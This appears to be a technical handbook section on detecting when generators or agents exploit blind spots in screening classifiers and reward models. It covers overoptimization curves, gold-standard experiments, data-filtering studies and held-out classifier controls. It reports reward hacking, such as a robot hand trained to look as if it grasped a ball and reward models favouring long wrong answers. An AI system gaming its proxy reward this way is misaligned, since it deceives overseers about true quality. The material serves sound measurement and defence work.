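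### Why noise alone cannot lower the gold score

Suppose a sample's true quality is X, and the proxy's score is X + Z, where Z is independent noise. If X and Z are both normally distributed, the expected quality of a sample whose score is s is

E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Gao and colleagues prove this and show that it holds approximately for non-normal noise that stays within a narrow range. The fraction at the end is the fixed factor from the earlier discussion of calibration. Because this factor is always positive, a higher score always predicts higher quality, and more selection always helps at least a little.

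The gold scores in the experiment fell, so the proxies' errors cannot have been of this kind. Either the noise had a different distribution, with rare but huge errors, or the errors depended on the type of answer, as they do with a blind spot. In the earlier example of an object passing through a wall, best-of-4 improves quality because it almost always chooses among ordinary episodes, where the score is informative, but best-of-1,000 lowers quality because it usually picks a blind-spot episode.

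A gold curve that rises more slowly than predicted and then flattens is compatible with a noisy classifier. If the curve turns downward by more than sampling error, the classifier has a more serious fault, and the operator should check what the selected episodes have in common.

### KL divergence as a measure of pressure

When selecting from a fixed generator, the operator can calculate the KL divergence without estimating any probabilities. For a threshold, the divergence is log(1/pass rate), which generalizes the log 2 for keeping half of the episodes. A pass rate of 61%, as in the earlier example, gives 0.49 nats, and 1% gives 4.6 nats.

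For best-of-n, let u be an episode's rank, from 0 for the lowest-scoring to 1 for the highest-scoring. Baseline episodes are spread evenly over the ranks. The rank of the best of n has density n uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density over the chosen episodes gives the formula quoted earlier, log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 100, this is 3.6 nats, about one nat less than for a threshold with a 1% pass rate, even though both keep one episode in 100. The threshold accepts only episodes from the top 1%, while the best of 100 falls below the top 1% in 37% of draws.

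The best-of-n formula assumes that no two episodes have the same score, but a classifier that outputs only "accept" or "reject" produces many ties. Drawing more candidates then only raises the chance that at least one passes, and the KL divergence never exceeds log(1/pass rate). An operator can increase the pressure further only by making the classifier's criterion stricter or by tuning the generator.

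The threshold formula is misleading on its own once the generator has been tuned. In the earlier example, tuning raised the pass rate from 61% to 90%, so log(1/pass rate) fell from 0.49 to 0.11 nats even though the pressure increased. The full divergence of the accepted episodes from the baseline generator includes a second term, the average over those episodes of log(probability under the tuned generator / probability under the baseline). This term is easy to calculate for a world model that writes text one token at a time, because the model supplies the probabilities. Many video generators don't supply them, so their operators may have to use the number of training steps or the average classifier score as the horizontal axis.

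KL divergence is a poor basis for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning needs much more of it than selection does. At 6 nats, a generator that uses selection may be well past its peak while one tuned with reinforcement learning is still improving. KL divergence also measures any change in the output, including changes unrelated to the score. If a world model starts generating walls in a different color, its KL divergence from the baseline rises but its quality stays the same. Gao and colleagues also point out that a very small but well-aimed change can alter behavior a lot.

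When they plotted the gold score against the proxy's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores but reached a higher peak gold score. The proxy's score is therefore the better axis for comparing a threshold with a tuned generator, if both use the same classifier.

Many operators add a penalty on KL divergence to keep a tuned generator near its baseline. In the experiments in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", this penalty raised the proxy's score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so the gap between the two scores grew. Its only effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training earlier. The paper cautions that this result may depend on the training settings.

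### Running the experiment on a screening classifier

An operator can run the experiment in two ways. One is to copy the synthetic set-up and train several small classifiers on labels from a gold model, to learn how exploitation depends on the classifiers' size and training data. The other is to apply pressure to the real classifier and have a gold standard judge what gets through, which measures exploitation of the classifier in use. The steps below are for the second.

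1. Choose a gold standard and keep it fixed. It must play no part in selecting episodes or tuning the generator, and it should see the whole episode, even if the classifier sees only a few frames.
2. Use the baseline generator to produce a large pool of episodes for each of many starting states, such as 1,000 episodes for each of 200 states, and score them all with the classifier.
3. Set aside some of the starting states, and use a random sample of their episodes to calibrate the classifier's score, as described earlier.
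4. On the other starting states, select with increasing pressure, for instance at pass rates of 61%, 30%, 10% and 1%, or with n = 4, 16, 64 and 256. Calculate the KL divergence for each level.
5. Have the gold standard judge the selected episodes. At each level, subtract the share it finds good from the share that the calibrated score predicted. The result is the proxy-gold gap.
6. If the generator is also being tuned, save copies of it at regular intervals. Generate episodes from the same starting states with each copy, screen them at the same threshold, and compare the bad share of accepted episodes with that of the baseline.
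7. Plot the predicted and measured quality against pressure. Fit a curve to the lower levels only, then check whether it predicts the higher ones.

For best-of-n, the operator can sort a pool's N episodes by the classifier's score and calculate how likely each is to be picked. In a random draw of n episodes from the pool, the i-th from the bottom is the best with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives their exact average over all possible draws, which is much less noisy than an average over a few random draws. With N = 1,000 and n = 100, the top 50 episodes account for more than 99% of the picks, so the operator needs few gold labels for the other 950. The estimate becomes noisy again as n approaches N, because it then depends on a few episodes per starting state.

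The formulas may not fit the results, because Gao and colleagues worked with scores that have no upper limit, while the share of good episodes can't exceed 100%. If 93% of accepted episodes are good at the mildest setting, the curve has little room to rise. A gold standard that gives graded scores avoids this problem. An operator with only good-or-bad verdicts can still plot the gap without fitting a formula.

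*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which studies repeated rounds of training, also points out that comparing mean scores misses disagreements among the highest-scoring outputs, which have the most influence on tuning. It instead compares the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores on 2,000 unseen instructions, every 300 training steps. It standardizes the scores to remove differences of scale, then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical. This catches a proxy that gives too many top scores. However, two judges can have the same distribution of scores while giving their high scores to completely different episodes, so an operator should also compare the classifier's verdicts with the gold standard's, episode by episode, near the top of the classifier's range.

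### Exact answers as the gold standard

Some tasks have a gold standard that isn't a learned model. A mathematics problem has a correct answer, a program passes or fails its tests, and a board game has rules that a few lines of code can check. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used correct answers to measure how the accuracy of best-of-n changes as n grows. A language model with 3 billion parameters answered each problem up to 512 times, a publicly available reward model scored the answers, and the researchers checked whether the highest-scoring one was right.

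Accuracy on the GSM8K school mathematics problems peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at n = 512, which is 5.2 nats from the baseline. Accuracy also fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500, a harder set, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult non-mathematical reasoning tasks. With two other reward models, accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell. These results are strong evidence that the decline Gao and colleagues found is not an artefact of their gold model. The decline also occurs well within the range of n that people use.

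In one problem, the correct answer is 100 pounds of laundry, but the reward model's top choice among 1,000 answers is a long, step-by-step explanation that arrives at 50. In another, it ranks a short, correct solution 976th. Yu and colleagues conclude that the reward model scores detailed explanations as if they were correct, an error that has more chances to occur as n grows.

Exact checks have weaknesses too. Many BigBench-Hard tasks are multiple choice, so even random guessing should score well above 1.7%. The reward model probably picked more and more answers in a format the checker couldn't parse, since the wrong answer it chose in the laundry problem also wasn't in the required format. If so, part of the drop reflects a failure to follow instructions rather than bad reasoning. Checking only the final answer also lets through faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number. A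 rules engine for simulated episodes would be limited in the same way. It could confirm that no object passed through a wall, but not that a person behaved believably, unless someone had written a rule for that.

### One number for the whole curve

An operator comparing ten classifiers needs a more compact measure than ten pairs of curves. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, propose a single number, γ. They fit the best-of-n formula to both the gold scores and the proxy scores, then divide the area between the two curves by the area under the gold curve. A γ of 0 means the proxy predicts the gold score at every level of pressure.

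They calculated γ for 14 public reward models on 500 mathematics problems with up to 1,024 answers each, and then compared it with the accuracy each reward model produced under best-of-n and after reinforcement learning. γ was strongly related to both, and explained more than 70% of the variation between reward models in accuracy after reinforcement learning. The best-of-n result on the same 500 problems is close to circular, because γ is calculated from best-of-n selection on those problems. The results on a separate set of Chinese examination questions and after reinforcement learning are more convincing.

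Kim and colleagues also calculated γ with two gold standards, correct answers and a learned reward model, and checked how well 16 test set designs predicted each version. Changing the gold standard changed the share of variation that each design explained by less than 0.01 for one of their two generators and by up to 0.11 for the other. A learned gold model can therefore be a good substitute for exact answers, but this was a favorable case because they used the reward model that had selected the most correct answers.

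The value of γ depends heavily on how far the curves extend, so two classifiers can be compared only over the same range of pressure. For the made-up proxy in the table above, γ is 0.37 if the operator stops at n = 16 and 0.95 at n = 1,024. γ also doesn't show the direction of the error, so a proxy that underrates its selections can have the same γ as one that overrates them. It becomes unstable when the gold score hardly improves, because the denominator is close to zero.

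Measuring γ also takes more than 500,000 model runs for each reward model. One shortcut is to design a small test set that predicts γ, and Kim and colleagues found that this works up to a point. One design explained about 90% of the variation in γ, but it predicted performance after reinforcement learning less well (74% against 83%) than a design that tracked γ less closely. This is another example of Goodhart's law, and they advise using γ to check a test set rather than as the target of its design.

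### How much pressure the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more training data makes a proxy harder to exploit, but they had no formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons that the proxy was trained on and K is the KL divergence that the operator allows, the best achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

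√(min{log M, K}).

The argument behind it assumes that answer quality is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The limit from pressure is σ√(2K), the most that selection can raise average quality by moving K nats from the baseline, however good the proxy is. The limit from data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the proxy has no data on any others. If a fraction p of those answers is relevant to a given prompt, the operator is in effect picking the best of about 2pM known answers, which is about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above average. The lower of the two limits applies.

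The experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and let each one select from up to 8,192 answers to 128 new prompts. With clean labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the formula still explained about 95%.

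These figures support the square root of log M less decisively than they seem to. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a formula using log M itself fitted almost as well (0.990 against 0.992), and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better. The square root of log M was clearly better only for the larger proxies trained on clean labels. The data do rule out gains proportional to M or to the square root of M.

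Extra labels let an operator apply only a little more pressure. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log M) by just 40%. Aouad and colleagues recommend that K grow in step with log(pM), so doubling the comparisons justifies about 0.7 more nats, or roughly twice as many candidates in best-of-n. This rule gives the growth of K but not its starting value, since p is unknown in practice.

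The formula covers the height of the peak but not the decline beyond it, so it can help an operator avoid exploitation but can't measure exploitation. It has not been tested on human preferences. Nor has it been tested on a generator whose parameters change during tuning, because the study reweighted a fixed set of answers instead of using reinforcement learning. The argument about comparisons also doesn't cover separate accept-or-reject labels, which screening classifiers usually learn from.

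### A simulated laboratory

Chemists who use generators to propose drug molecules face the same problem, and each label costs them more. A predictor trained on past laboratory results scores the proposed molecules, but the only real gold standard is to make each molecule and test it. *Molecular Assays Simulator to Unravel Predictors Hacking in Goal-Directed Molecular Generations* (Gendreau, Turk and colleagues, 2023) replaces the laboratory with a neural network that returns a value for any molecule. These values have no chemical meaning, but they are true by construction, so the researchers could find the true result for every molecule the generator proposed.

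One study trained logistic regressions or random forests on a small initial sample of molecules with their simulated results. It then optimized new molecules for the predicted values, kept those predicted to meet the target, and looked up their true values. Many of the selected molecules were false positives, even when the predictor had done excellently on the usual performance measures. Of these studies, this one is the closest to accept-or-reject screening, because it counts the bad samples among those accepted. *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation* uses a similar arrangement, in which a molecule counts as good if its simulated result is above a fixed threshold.

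The problem was more apparent when molecules had to satisfy two requirements at once. No molecule in the training sample met both, so the predictors had to extrapolate. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* likewise traces reward hacking to inputs that differ from a predictor's training data. Screening often combines requirements too. A classifier may have learned from many episodes with correct physics and many with a completed task, but few with both, which are the episodes the generator is tuned to produce.

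Gendreau and colleagues built their simulator because earlier artificial gold standards were much easier for predictors to learn than real biological tests. An easy gold standard makes the proxy look accurate and the gap look small. An operator who builds a synthetic experiment should therefore check that the replica classifiers make about as many errors on baseline samples as the real classifier does.

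### When the gold standard is wrong

The comparison with a gold model works only if the gold model rejects the episodes that exploit the classifier. The gold model and the classifier may share blind spots, for example because they started from the same pretrained network or learned from the same labels. In the earlier case, the generator found a blind spot and the true bad share rose from 6.6% to 36.7%. If the gold model caught every bad episode from the baseline generator but only a fifth of those from the tuned one, the measured bad share would rise only to 7.3%, an increase of less than one point instead of 30. A small gap between the classifier's score and the gold model's is therefore good evidence of little exploitation only if there is reason to think their errors differ. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models among the reasons their synthetic results might not carry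 over to real use.

A larger gold model can still have this problem. More parameters help with subtle judgements, but a gold model that is given the same eight frames as the classifier will also miss the cup passing through the table.

The gold model can also be wrong in ways that have nothing to do with the classifier. The synthetic experiment defines the gold model's score as the truth, so no result can reveal the gold model's mistakes. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, because it leaves out the difference between what the judge rewards and what people want. They cite a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Human judges had approved of the hand, so a perfect copy of their judgement would have approved of it too. Wen and colleagues add that much theoretical work assumes access to a gold reward function,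 which may not exist when the goal is human preference. For simulated episodes, the results of training an agent on them provide a gold standard that depends less on appearances.

An operator also cannot apply numbers from a synthetic experiment to the real classifier, because the constants a and b are specific to one combination of proxy, gold model and generator. Gao and colleagues saw similar curves in a second set of experiments, on answering questions using web pages, and the studies with exact answers suggest that the rise and fall is common, but the location of the peak varies. The synthetic proxy is also trained on labels that follow one consistent rule, whereas a real classifier's labels come from people who disagree, get tired and overlook the same subtle defects. The real classifier's errors may therefore be more systematic, and a generator could exploit them at a lower KL divergence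 than in the synthetic experiment.

The synthetic version is most useful for choosing between designs, such as a larger classifier or more labels. To decide how far to tune a particular generator, the operator should apply the gold standard to the episodes the real classifier accepts and have people judge a sample of them at two or three levels of pressure. If the human and gold-model verdicts diverge as pressure increases, the generator has begun to exploit errors in the gold model too.

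## Using the results of training as the gold standard

A gold model that evaluates the episodes themselves may miss the same defects as the classifier. The operator can avoid this by training a model on the accepted samples and testing it on real tasks. If cups pass through table edges in the training episodes, a robot that learns from them will probably knock cups into real tables, even if the episodes looked convincing. The test grades a whole training set, so it can't identify individual bad episodes, but it measures performance on real tasks, which is what the operator ultimately cares about.

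### Procedure

1. Fix the number of distinct accepted samples, for example 10,000 episodes. A strict filter then needs a larger raw pool: about 16,400 episodes at a pass rate of 61%, and a million at 1%.
2. Build one training set for each level of pressure. Use the baseline generator at several thresholds, then copies of the generator saved during tuning, all screened at one threshold. Record each set's average classifier score.
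3. Train a fresh model on each set, with the same starting weights, settings and number of steps. Repeat with several random seeds, because two runs on identical data can differ.
4. Test every model on the same real tasks, which must have played no part in training the classifier or choosing the threshold.
5. Plot task performance against the average classifier score, and look for a point where performance turns down while the score still rises.

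To convert the measured loss of performance into a share of bad episodes, the operator can mix known bad episodes into a clean set at 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, train on each mixture, and see which one lowers performance as much as the tuned generator's output does. The estimate is good only if the known bad episodes are about as harmful as those in the classifier's blind spot.

### Gao's experiment on web text

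Gao ran the selection version of this experiment in 2021, using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, in place of the generator. The screening classifier was a shallow model trained to distinguish unfiltered Common Crawl from OpenWebText2, a collection of pages linked from Reddit. The filter kept a document if a randomly drawn threshold exceeded one minus the document's score, so some low-scoring text got through at every setting.

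Gao tried six filter settings, which discarded between 41% and 93% of documents. At each setting, he filtered enough of Common Crawl to collect 40 GB, then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters on it. He tested the models on 13 tasks, including reading comprehension, physical common sense and medical questions.

Average accuracy rose at first and then fell as the filter got stricter. Several tasks stayed near chance or were too noisy to show a trend, but accuracy on most of the others also rose and then fell. On almost every task, a looser setting than the strictest produced the best model, but the best setting varied. Accuracy on PubmedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts, fell especially suddenly. GPT-3's developers had used a similar filter to discard about 98.7% of their documents, which is stricter than anything Gao tried. Gao's error bars cover the choice of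 test questions but not the variation between training runs, so the exact peak is uncertain.

In a second test, Gao trained another classifier to tell books from OpenWebText and used it to measure how book-like each filtered set was. If the original classifier recognized quality in general, stricter filtering should have made the text more book-like, because junk web pages don't resemble books. Instead, the amount of book-like text stayed about level until the filter was discarding around 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear even earlier. Performance on the related tasks fell somewhat later than the amount of related text. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of passages from novels, performance fell when the filter was discarding about 20 percentage points more of the documents than when book-like text dropped.

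This supports Gao's explanation that the classifier scored text on its resemblance to OpenWebText2 rather than its quality. But it is mainly evidence that the classifier rejected good text, not that it accepted bad text. Forty gigabytes of excellent news articles would have a bad share of zero but would still prepare a model poorly for questions about novels. Gao also cautioned that he had tested only one classifier.

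### Later filtering studies

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, found less of a downturn. They trained models with 350 million parameters on the top-scoring part of another web crawl, and avoided filtering so strictly that they would have had to repeat data. They compared classifiers, each trained to recognize a different reference set of good text. With four of the five reference sets, accuracy on school science questions generally kept rising as the filter tightened. It dipped only with the fifth, a set of mathematical web pages, probably because the selected text became too specialized.

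Nait Saada and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted the reference text. As filtering became stricter, prediction usually improved and then worsened. With two of the reference sets, strict filtering left the model worse at predicting the reference text than a model trained on unfiltered data. The classifier's score depends on how much more common a text is in the reference set than on the web, so reference-like text that is also typical of the web scores poorly. When the researchers split one reference set into tenths by score, stricter filtering steadily improved prediction of the top tenth and badly hurt prediction of the bottom tenth. The top tenth happened to be closer to the science questions.

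So the same filter removed too much by one gold standard and too little by another. The operator has to choose the real tasks before looking at the results, or it will be easy to find a test that supports either conclusion. The study also found that one classifier had probably learned to treat shortness as quality, because its reference set contained unusually short documents. But for most of the classifiers, the benchmark results give little evidence that exploitation is a reason to filter less.

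A downturn can also depend on the size of the model being trained. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared training on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of web documents, ranked by their similarity to benchmark tasks. The top 3% worked best at 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training compute, and the top 30% worked best at 10²³. The ranking was the same in both cases, so ranking errors alone cannot explain the shift. The paper suggests that larger models can learn more from noisy but diverse text. Nait Saada and colleagues looked for a similar trend and found none that was clear above the noise, so it would be sensible to run the experiment at two model sizes.

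In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue that with enough compute the best filter is no filter. They applied five filters to a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl. The loosest kept half of the sample, and the strictest, which ends with a quality classifier, kept 2.1%. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, often with many passes over the same text, and measured how well each predicted three other text collections. The smallest model did better with most of the filters than with none. From 330 million parameters upward, models trained for long enough did best without filtering.

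Mohri and colleagues did further runs with larger samples and models of up to 7 billion parameters. From these, they estimate that training on all of Common Crawl would overtake training on one widely used filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest training run they cite, so filtering makes sense for now.

These results do not support exploitation as the explanation, but they do not rule it out, because the datasets differed in size. The strictest filter left about 14 million tokens, which a large model soon exhausts. When Mohri and colleagues increased that set to 100 million tokens, training on the unfiltered text still gave better results, but the unfiltered set was almost seven times larger.

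Their experiments with junk are more directly relevant to generated data. They tripled the size of the sample by adding documents with the words in random order, and the 330-million-parameter model eventually did better than it had without them. So an unchanged score on real tasks does not prove that the share of bad samples is unchanged, since the trained model may not be harmed by that kind of bad sample. Mohri and colleagues expect wrong information to be more harmful than noise, as when many documents give Copenhagen as the capital of France. A generated episode in which the gripper misses a cup and the cup rises anyway is more like wrong information than noise, because it teaches the robot the wrong consequence of an action.

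They also give a simple mathematical model in which a prediction is a weighted vote among similar training examples. Filtering improves the prediction only if

(share of wrong examples accepted) / (share of correct examples accepted) < 1.

In the earlier blind-spot example, the ratio is 0.87 (82.5% divided by 95%), so screening would still help slightly even though the bad share rose sharply. An operator who compares screened with unscreened data could therefore miss severe exploitation. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* reports that verifying generated web environments improved agents' performance on three established web benchmarks. This is good evidence that verification is useful, but a comparison with unverified environments doesn't measure exploitation.

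### Agents in generated and real environments

For generated experience, the operator can also compare an agent's score in the accepted environments with its score in real or hand-built ones, using matching tasks and starting states. World models have biases before anyone tunes them, so a gap alone is not evidence of exploitation. In *DreamTrue* (2026), people judged videos that world models had generated from 240 recorded robot action sequences. Existing models often showed failed grasps as successes, and their success rates differed from the true ones by 12.9 percentage points on average. A model trained to follow the actions more faithfully reduced this to 7.1 points. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that tasks were easier in both world models it tested than on a real robot. The operator should therefore measure how much the gap grows between the baseline generator and the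 tuned one.

Two studies from 2026 report an agent's scores before and after training in generated environments. In *GUI-GENESIS*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) used a code-writing model to rebuild tasks from real phone apps as small web apps. The model also wrote a test that tried to complete each task, and the researchers kept only the apps that passed within five attempts. In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy inside a video world model and used an image classifier to decide whether each episode had succeeded.

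| Study | Where and how the agent was scored | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Generated apps, vision-language judge | 63.8% | 71.8% | 8.1 points |
| Cao and colleagues | Generated apps, exact check in code | 38.9% | 49.0% | 10.1 points |
| Cao and colleagues | Real apps, human judgement | 36.9% | 42.3% | 5.4 points |
| Davies and colleagues | World model, image classifier | 60.1% | 71.9% | 11.8 points |
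| Davies and colleagues | Hand-built simulator, exact check | 61.7% | 73.2% | 11.5 points |

In the phone-app study, the choice of judge made more difference than the choice of environment. After training, the vision-language judge's score was 23 points above the exact check's in the same generated apps. In one case, the judge missed that the agent had chosen the wrong stops for a taxi ride. The exact check's score was 7 points above the score in the real apps. That gap had widened from 2 points, as one would expect if the agent had learned some habits that only work in the generated apps. But with only 149 tasks, the widening amounts to seven tasks and could easily be chance.

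Davies and colleagues found almost no difference in gains, although their scoring rule was easy to exploit because a single frame wrongly classified as a success earned the reward. They deliberately trained for only 200 steps. The result is encouraging for that amount of training, but it is weak evidence of what would happen after 2,000 steps.

Neither study tuned its generator against a screening classifier, beyond the five attempts per app. They show how the gap changes when an *agent* trains in a generated environment, which is a separate source of pressure. To isolate the generator's contribution, the operator should test agents that never trained in any generated environment. Davies and colleagues did this with eight fixed policies and found an average difference of 2.8 points between the world model and the simulator. Repeating that measurement on successive copies of a tuned generator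 would show whether tuning widens the gap.

Reported results can also hide a downturn. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) trained robot policies in seven world models, and the policies all improved in a hand-built simulator, though less than policies trained directly in that simulator. But it reports the highest score each policy reached during training, so a policy that peaked early and then collapsed would still have a good reported score. The measured gain also depends on the starting positions. In *WoVR+* (2026), training on trajectories from a world model raised success from 71% to 91% with fixed starting positions, but only from 72.7% to 76.6% with random ones.

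### Confounds and controls

Performance on real tasks can fall even when every sample is good, for example because the generator's output has become less diverse. A tuned generator might produce 10,000 flawless episodes of a robot opening the same drawer, and a robot trained on them would not learn to do anything else in the kitchen. Nait Saada and colleagues saw a possible sign of this problem when they sorted web text into bands by score and trained a model on each. Models trained on middling bands predicted the top 5% of text better than a model trained on that 5%, perhaps because the middling bands were more diverse. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that the limited range of tasks in synthetic environments encourages overfitting.

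The control is a random subset of the baseline generator's accepted episodes, matched to the tuned generator's accepted set in size and diversity. The operator ignores the episodes' scores and draws the same number for each task, object and starting state as the tuned set contains. If a robot trained on this subset does just as badly as one trained on the tuned set, the tuned set's narrowness explains the fall in performance. If it does clearly better, something is wrong with the tuned episodes themselves. The operator shouldn't match the two sets on what happens in the episodes, such as how objects move, because that could copy the classifier's blind spot into the control.

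A second confound is that strict filters leave less distinct data. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) had to repeat its Arabic text ten times when keeping the top 10% and five times when keeping the top 20%. The operator can avoid this by generating more candidates until every set has the same number of distinct samples. If that isn't possible, the operator can cut the loosely filtered set to the size of the strict one and repeat both equally often. Near-duplicates should count as one sample, since a tuned generator may produce thousands of them.

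Gao's second test detected domain mismatch, where the classifier favours one kind of content and the real tasks need another. To control for it, the operator can filter each kind of task separately and keep the same fraction of each, so that stricter filtering no longer changes the mix. If the downturn disappears, the classifier was probably discarding whole categories that the trained model needed. If the downturn remains, the operator should have people look at the high-scoring episodes within each category.

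## Checking accepted samples with held-out classifiers

A *held-out classifier* is a second classifier for the same property that played no part in selecting episodes or tuning the generator. It scores each episode separately and takes little more computing power to run than the screening classifier. Training a robot on each set of episodes takes a lot of computing power and evaluates only the set as a whole. If tuning has led the generator to produce episodes that the screening classifier wrongly accepts, the held-out classifier should reject many of the accepted episodes, unless it makes the same errors.

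### Procedure

1. Train the held-out classifier before tuning starts, and keep its scores out of every decision about the generator, including the decision to stop tuning.
2. Generate episodes with the baseline generator, screen them at the usual threshold, and run the held-out classifier on the accepted ones. Record the share that it rejects, which is the *flagged share*.
3. Do the same with the tuned generator, using the same starting states and the same threshold.
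4. Compare the two flagged shares.

These steps need no human labels, so the operator can check every accepted episode instead of a sample. With 10,000 episodes per generator, the standard error of the share flagged is at most half a percentage point. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the held-out classifier's mistakes.

In the earlier blind-spot example, the true bad share rose from 6.6% to 36.7%. Suppose the held-out classifier catches 90% of bad episodes and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. It then flags 10.6% of the baseline's accepted episodes and 36% of the tuned generator's (0.90 × 36.7% + 0.05 × 63.3%). The measured rise is about 26 points and the true one is 30, so the operator can correctly conclude that the bad share rose substantially. The 36% is close to the true share only because the missed bad episodes and the wrongly flagged good ones nearly cancel out. In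 the baseline, the wrongly flagged good episodes outnumber the missed bad ones, so the classifier overstates the bad share. An operator who has estimated the two error rates from human labels can correct for them.

### Three degrees of independence

A held-out classifier is useful only to the extent that its errors differ from the screening classifier's. The smallest change from the screening classifier is to train the same design on the same data with a different random seed. If the new classifier's scores fall behind the screening classifier's during tuning, the generator has exploited a quirk of one training run, called a *model-specific* blind spot.

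The next step is to train a held-out classifier on different labelled episodes of the same kind. Suppose every episode with a red cup in the original training data happened to be good. Any classifier trained on those data may then score red cups too highly, whatever its seed, while one trained on other episodes will not. A drop that appears only with different data therefore indicates a *data-specific* blind spot.

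A held-out classifier differs most from the one used for filtering when it has a different architecture or different pretraining. Preferably, it also takes different input, such as the whole clip instead of eight frames.

| What differs in the held-out classifier | What it still shares with the screening classifier | Likely cause if scores drop only from this row down | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
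| Random seed | Data, architecture, pretraining | Chance in one training run | Average several runs |
| Training data | Architecture, pretraining, labelling rules | Chance patterns in the training data | More labelled episodes |
| Architecture or pretraining | Labelling rules, often much of the pretraining data | Something the design cannot detect | Another design or fuller input |

An operator with only one held-out classifier should make it as different as possible from the filtering classifier, to have the best chance of noticing a problem. But if the two differ in every respect, the operator can't tell which difference caused a drop in score. Finding the cause requires several held-out classifiers, each differing from the filtering classifier in one respect.

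### A dispute over molecule design

Chemists have tested controls of this kind on generators that propose drug molecules, where a classifier predicts whether each molecule will be active against a biological target. In 2019, Renz and colleagues used three small datasets from ChEMBL, a public database of laboratory results, each for a different target (EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2). They split each dataset at random into two halves with the same proportion of active molecules, then trained three classifiers:

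- The *optimization classifier* learned from the first half, and its score was the one the generators tried to raise.
- The *model control* learned from the same half with a different random seed.
- The *data control* learned from the second half.

All three were random forests, which are collections of decision trees. The score is the share of trees that classify a molecule as active.

Renz and colleagues then ran three generators: a genetic algorithm that changed and combined molecules and kept the best, a neural network that wrote molecules as text strings and was repeatedly fine-tuned on its own top scorers, and a search through a space of numerical codes that each decode to a molecule. In all three cases, the optimization score rose while the control scores lagged behind and sometimes fell. The generated molecules also resembled the first half of the data more than the second. Renz and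 colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of one model and its training data.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, pointed out that this argument assumes, without testing it, that the molecules that score highest with one classifier also score high with the others before any optimization. The three classifiers were about equally good at ranking active molecules above inactive ones, but they could still disagree about which molecules belong at the top.

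To test the assumption, Langevin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a tenth of each dataset kept out of all training. They enlarged this sample tenfold with close chemical variants of its molecules. The variants didn't need laboratory results because the test only compared scores with each other, and none of the molecules came from a generator. The average difference between the optimization and data-control scores grew with the optimization score and reached about 0.3 among the top scorers on all three datasets. On EGFR, even the molecules with the highest optimization scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, had data-control scores below 0.2.

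Such disagreement is unsurprising because the datasets were small. They contained 667 to 842 molecules, of which 40 to 140 were active, so the half used to train an EGFR classifier included only about 20 active molecules. The model control, trained on the same half as the optimization classifier, did not show the same growing gap.

The generated molecules' resemblance to the first half of the data can also be explained more simply by classifiers' tendency to give high scores to molecules like the active ones they were trained on. Any search for high scores will therefore favour such molecules. On two of the three datasets, the 5% of held-out molecules with the highest optimization scores were already much more similar to the first half.

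### The matched-score baseline

Since the classifiers disagree more at higher scores, a generator that produces more high-scoring samples will widen the gap even if it exploits nothing. Langevin and colleagues correct for this by asking what control score the baseline data would predict for the optimization scores that the generator now reaches. If s is the optimization score, c the control score and t the stage of tuning, the expected distribution of control scores is

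P_t(c) = Σ_s P(c | s) × P_t(s).

P(c | s) is estimated from baseline samples and stays fixed, while P_t(s) is estimated from the samples the generator produces at stage t. This is the calibration described earlier for selection, with a second classifier's score in place of gold-standard labels.

Here is how it works for accepted robot episodes, with made-up numbers:

| Screening score | Average control score on baseline episodes | Share of baseline's accepted episodes | Share of tuned generator's accepted episodes |
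|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 0.55 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.7–0.9 | 0.70 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.75 | 10% | 60% |

The average control score for the baseline is 0.63. For the tuned generator, the expected average is 0.10 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.75, or 0.715. If each episode scores at the middle of its band, the average screening score rises from about 0.72 to 0.87. The gap between the two classifiers' average scores then grows from about 0.09 to 0.16, even without exploitation.

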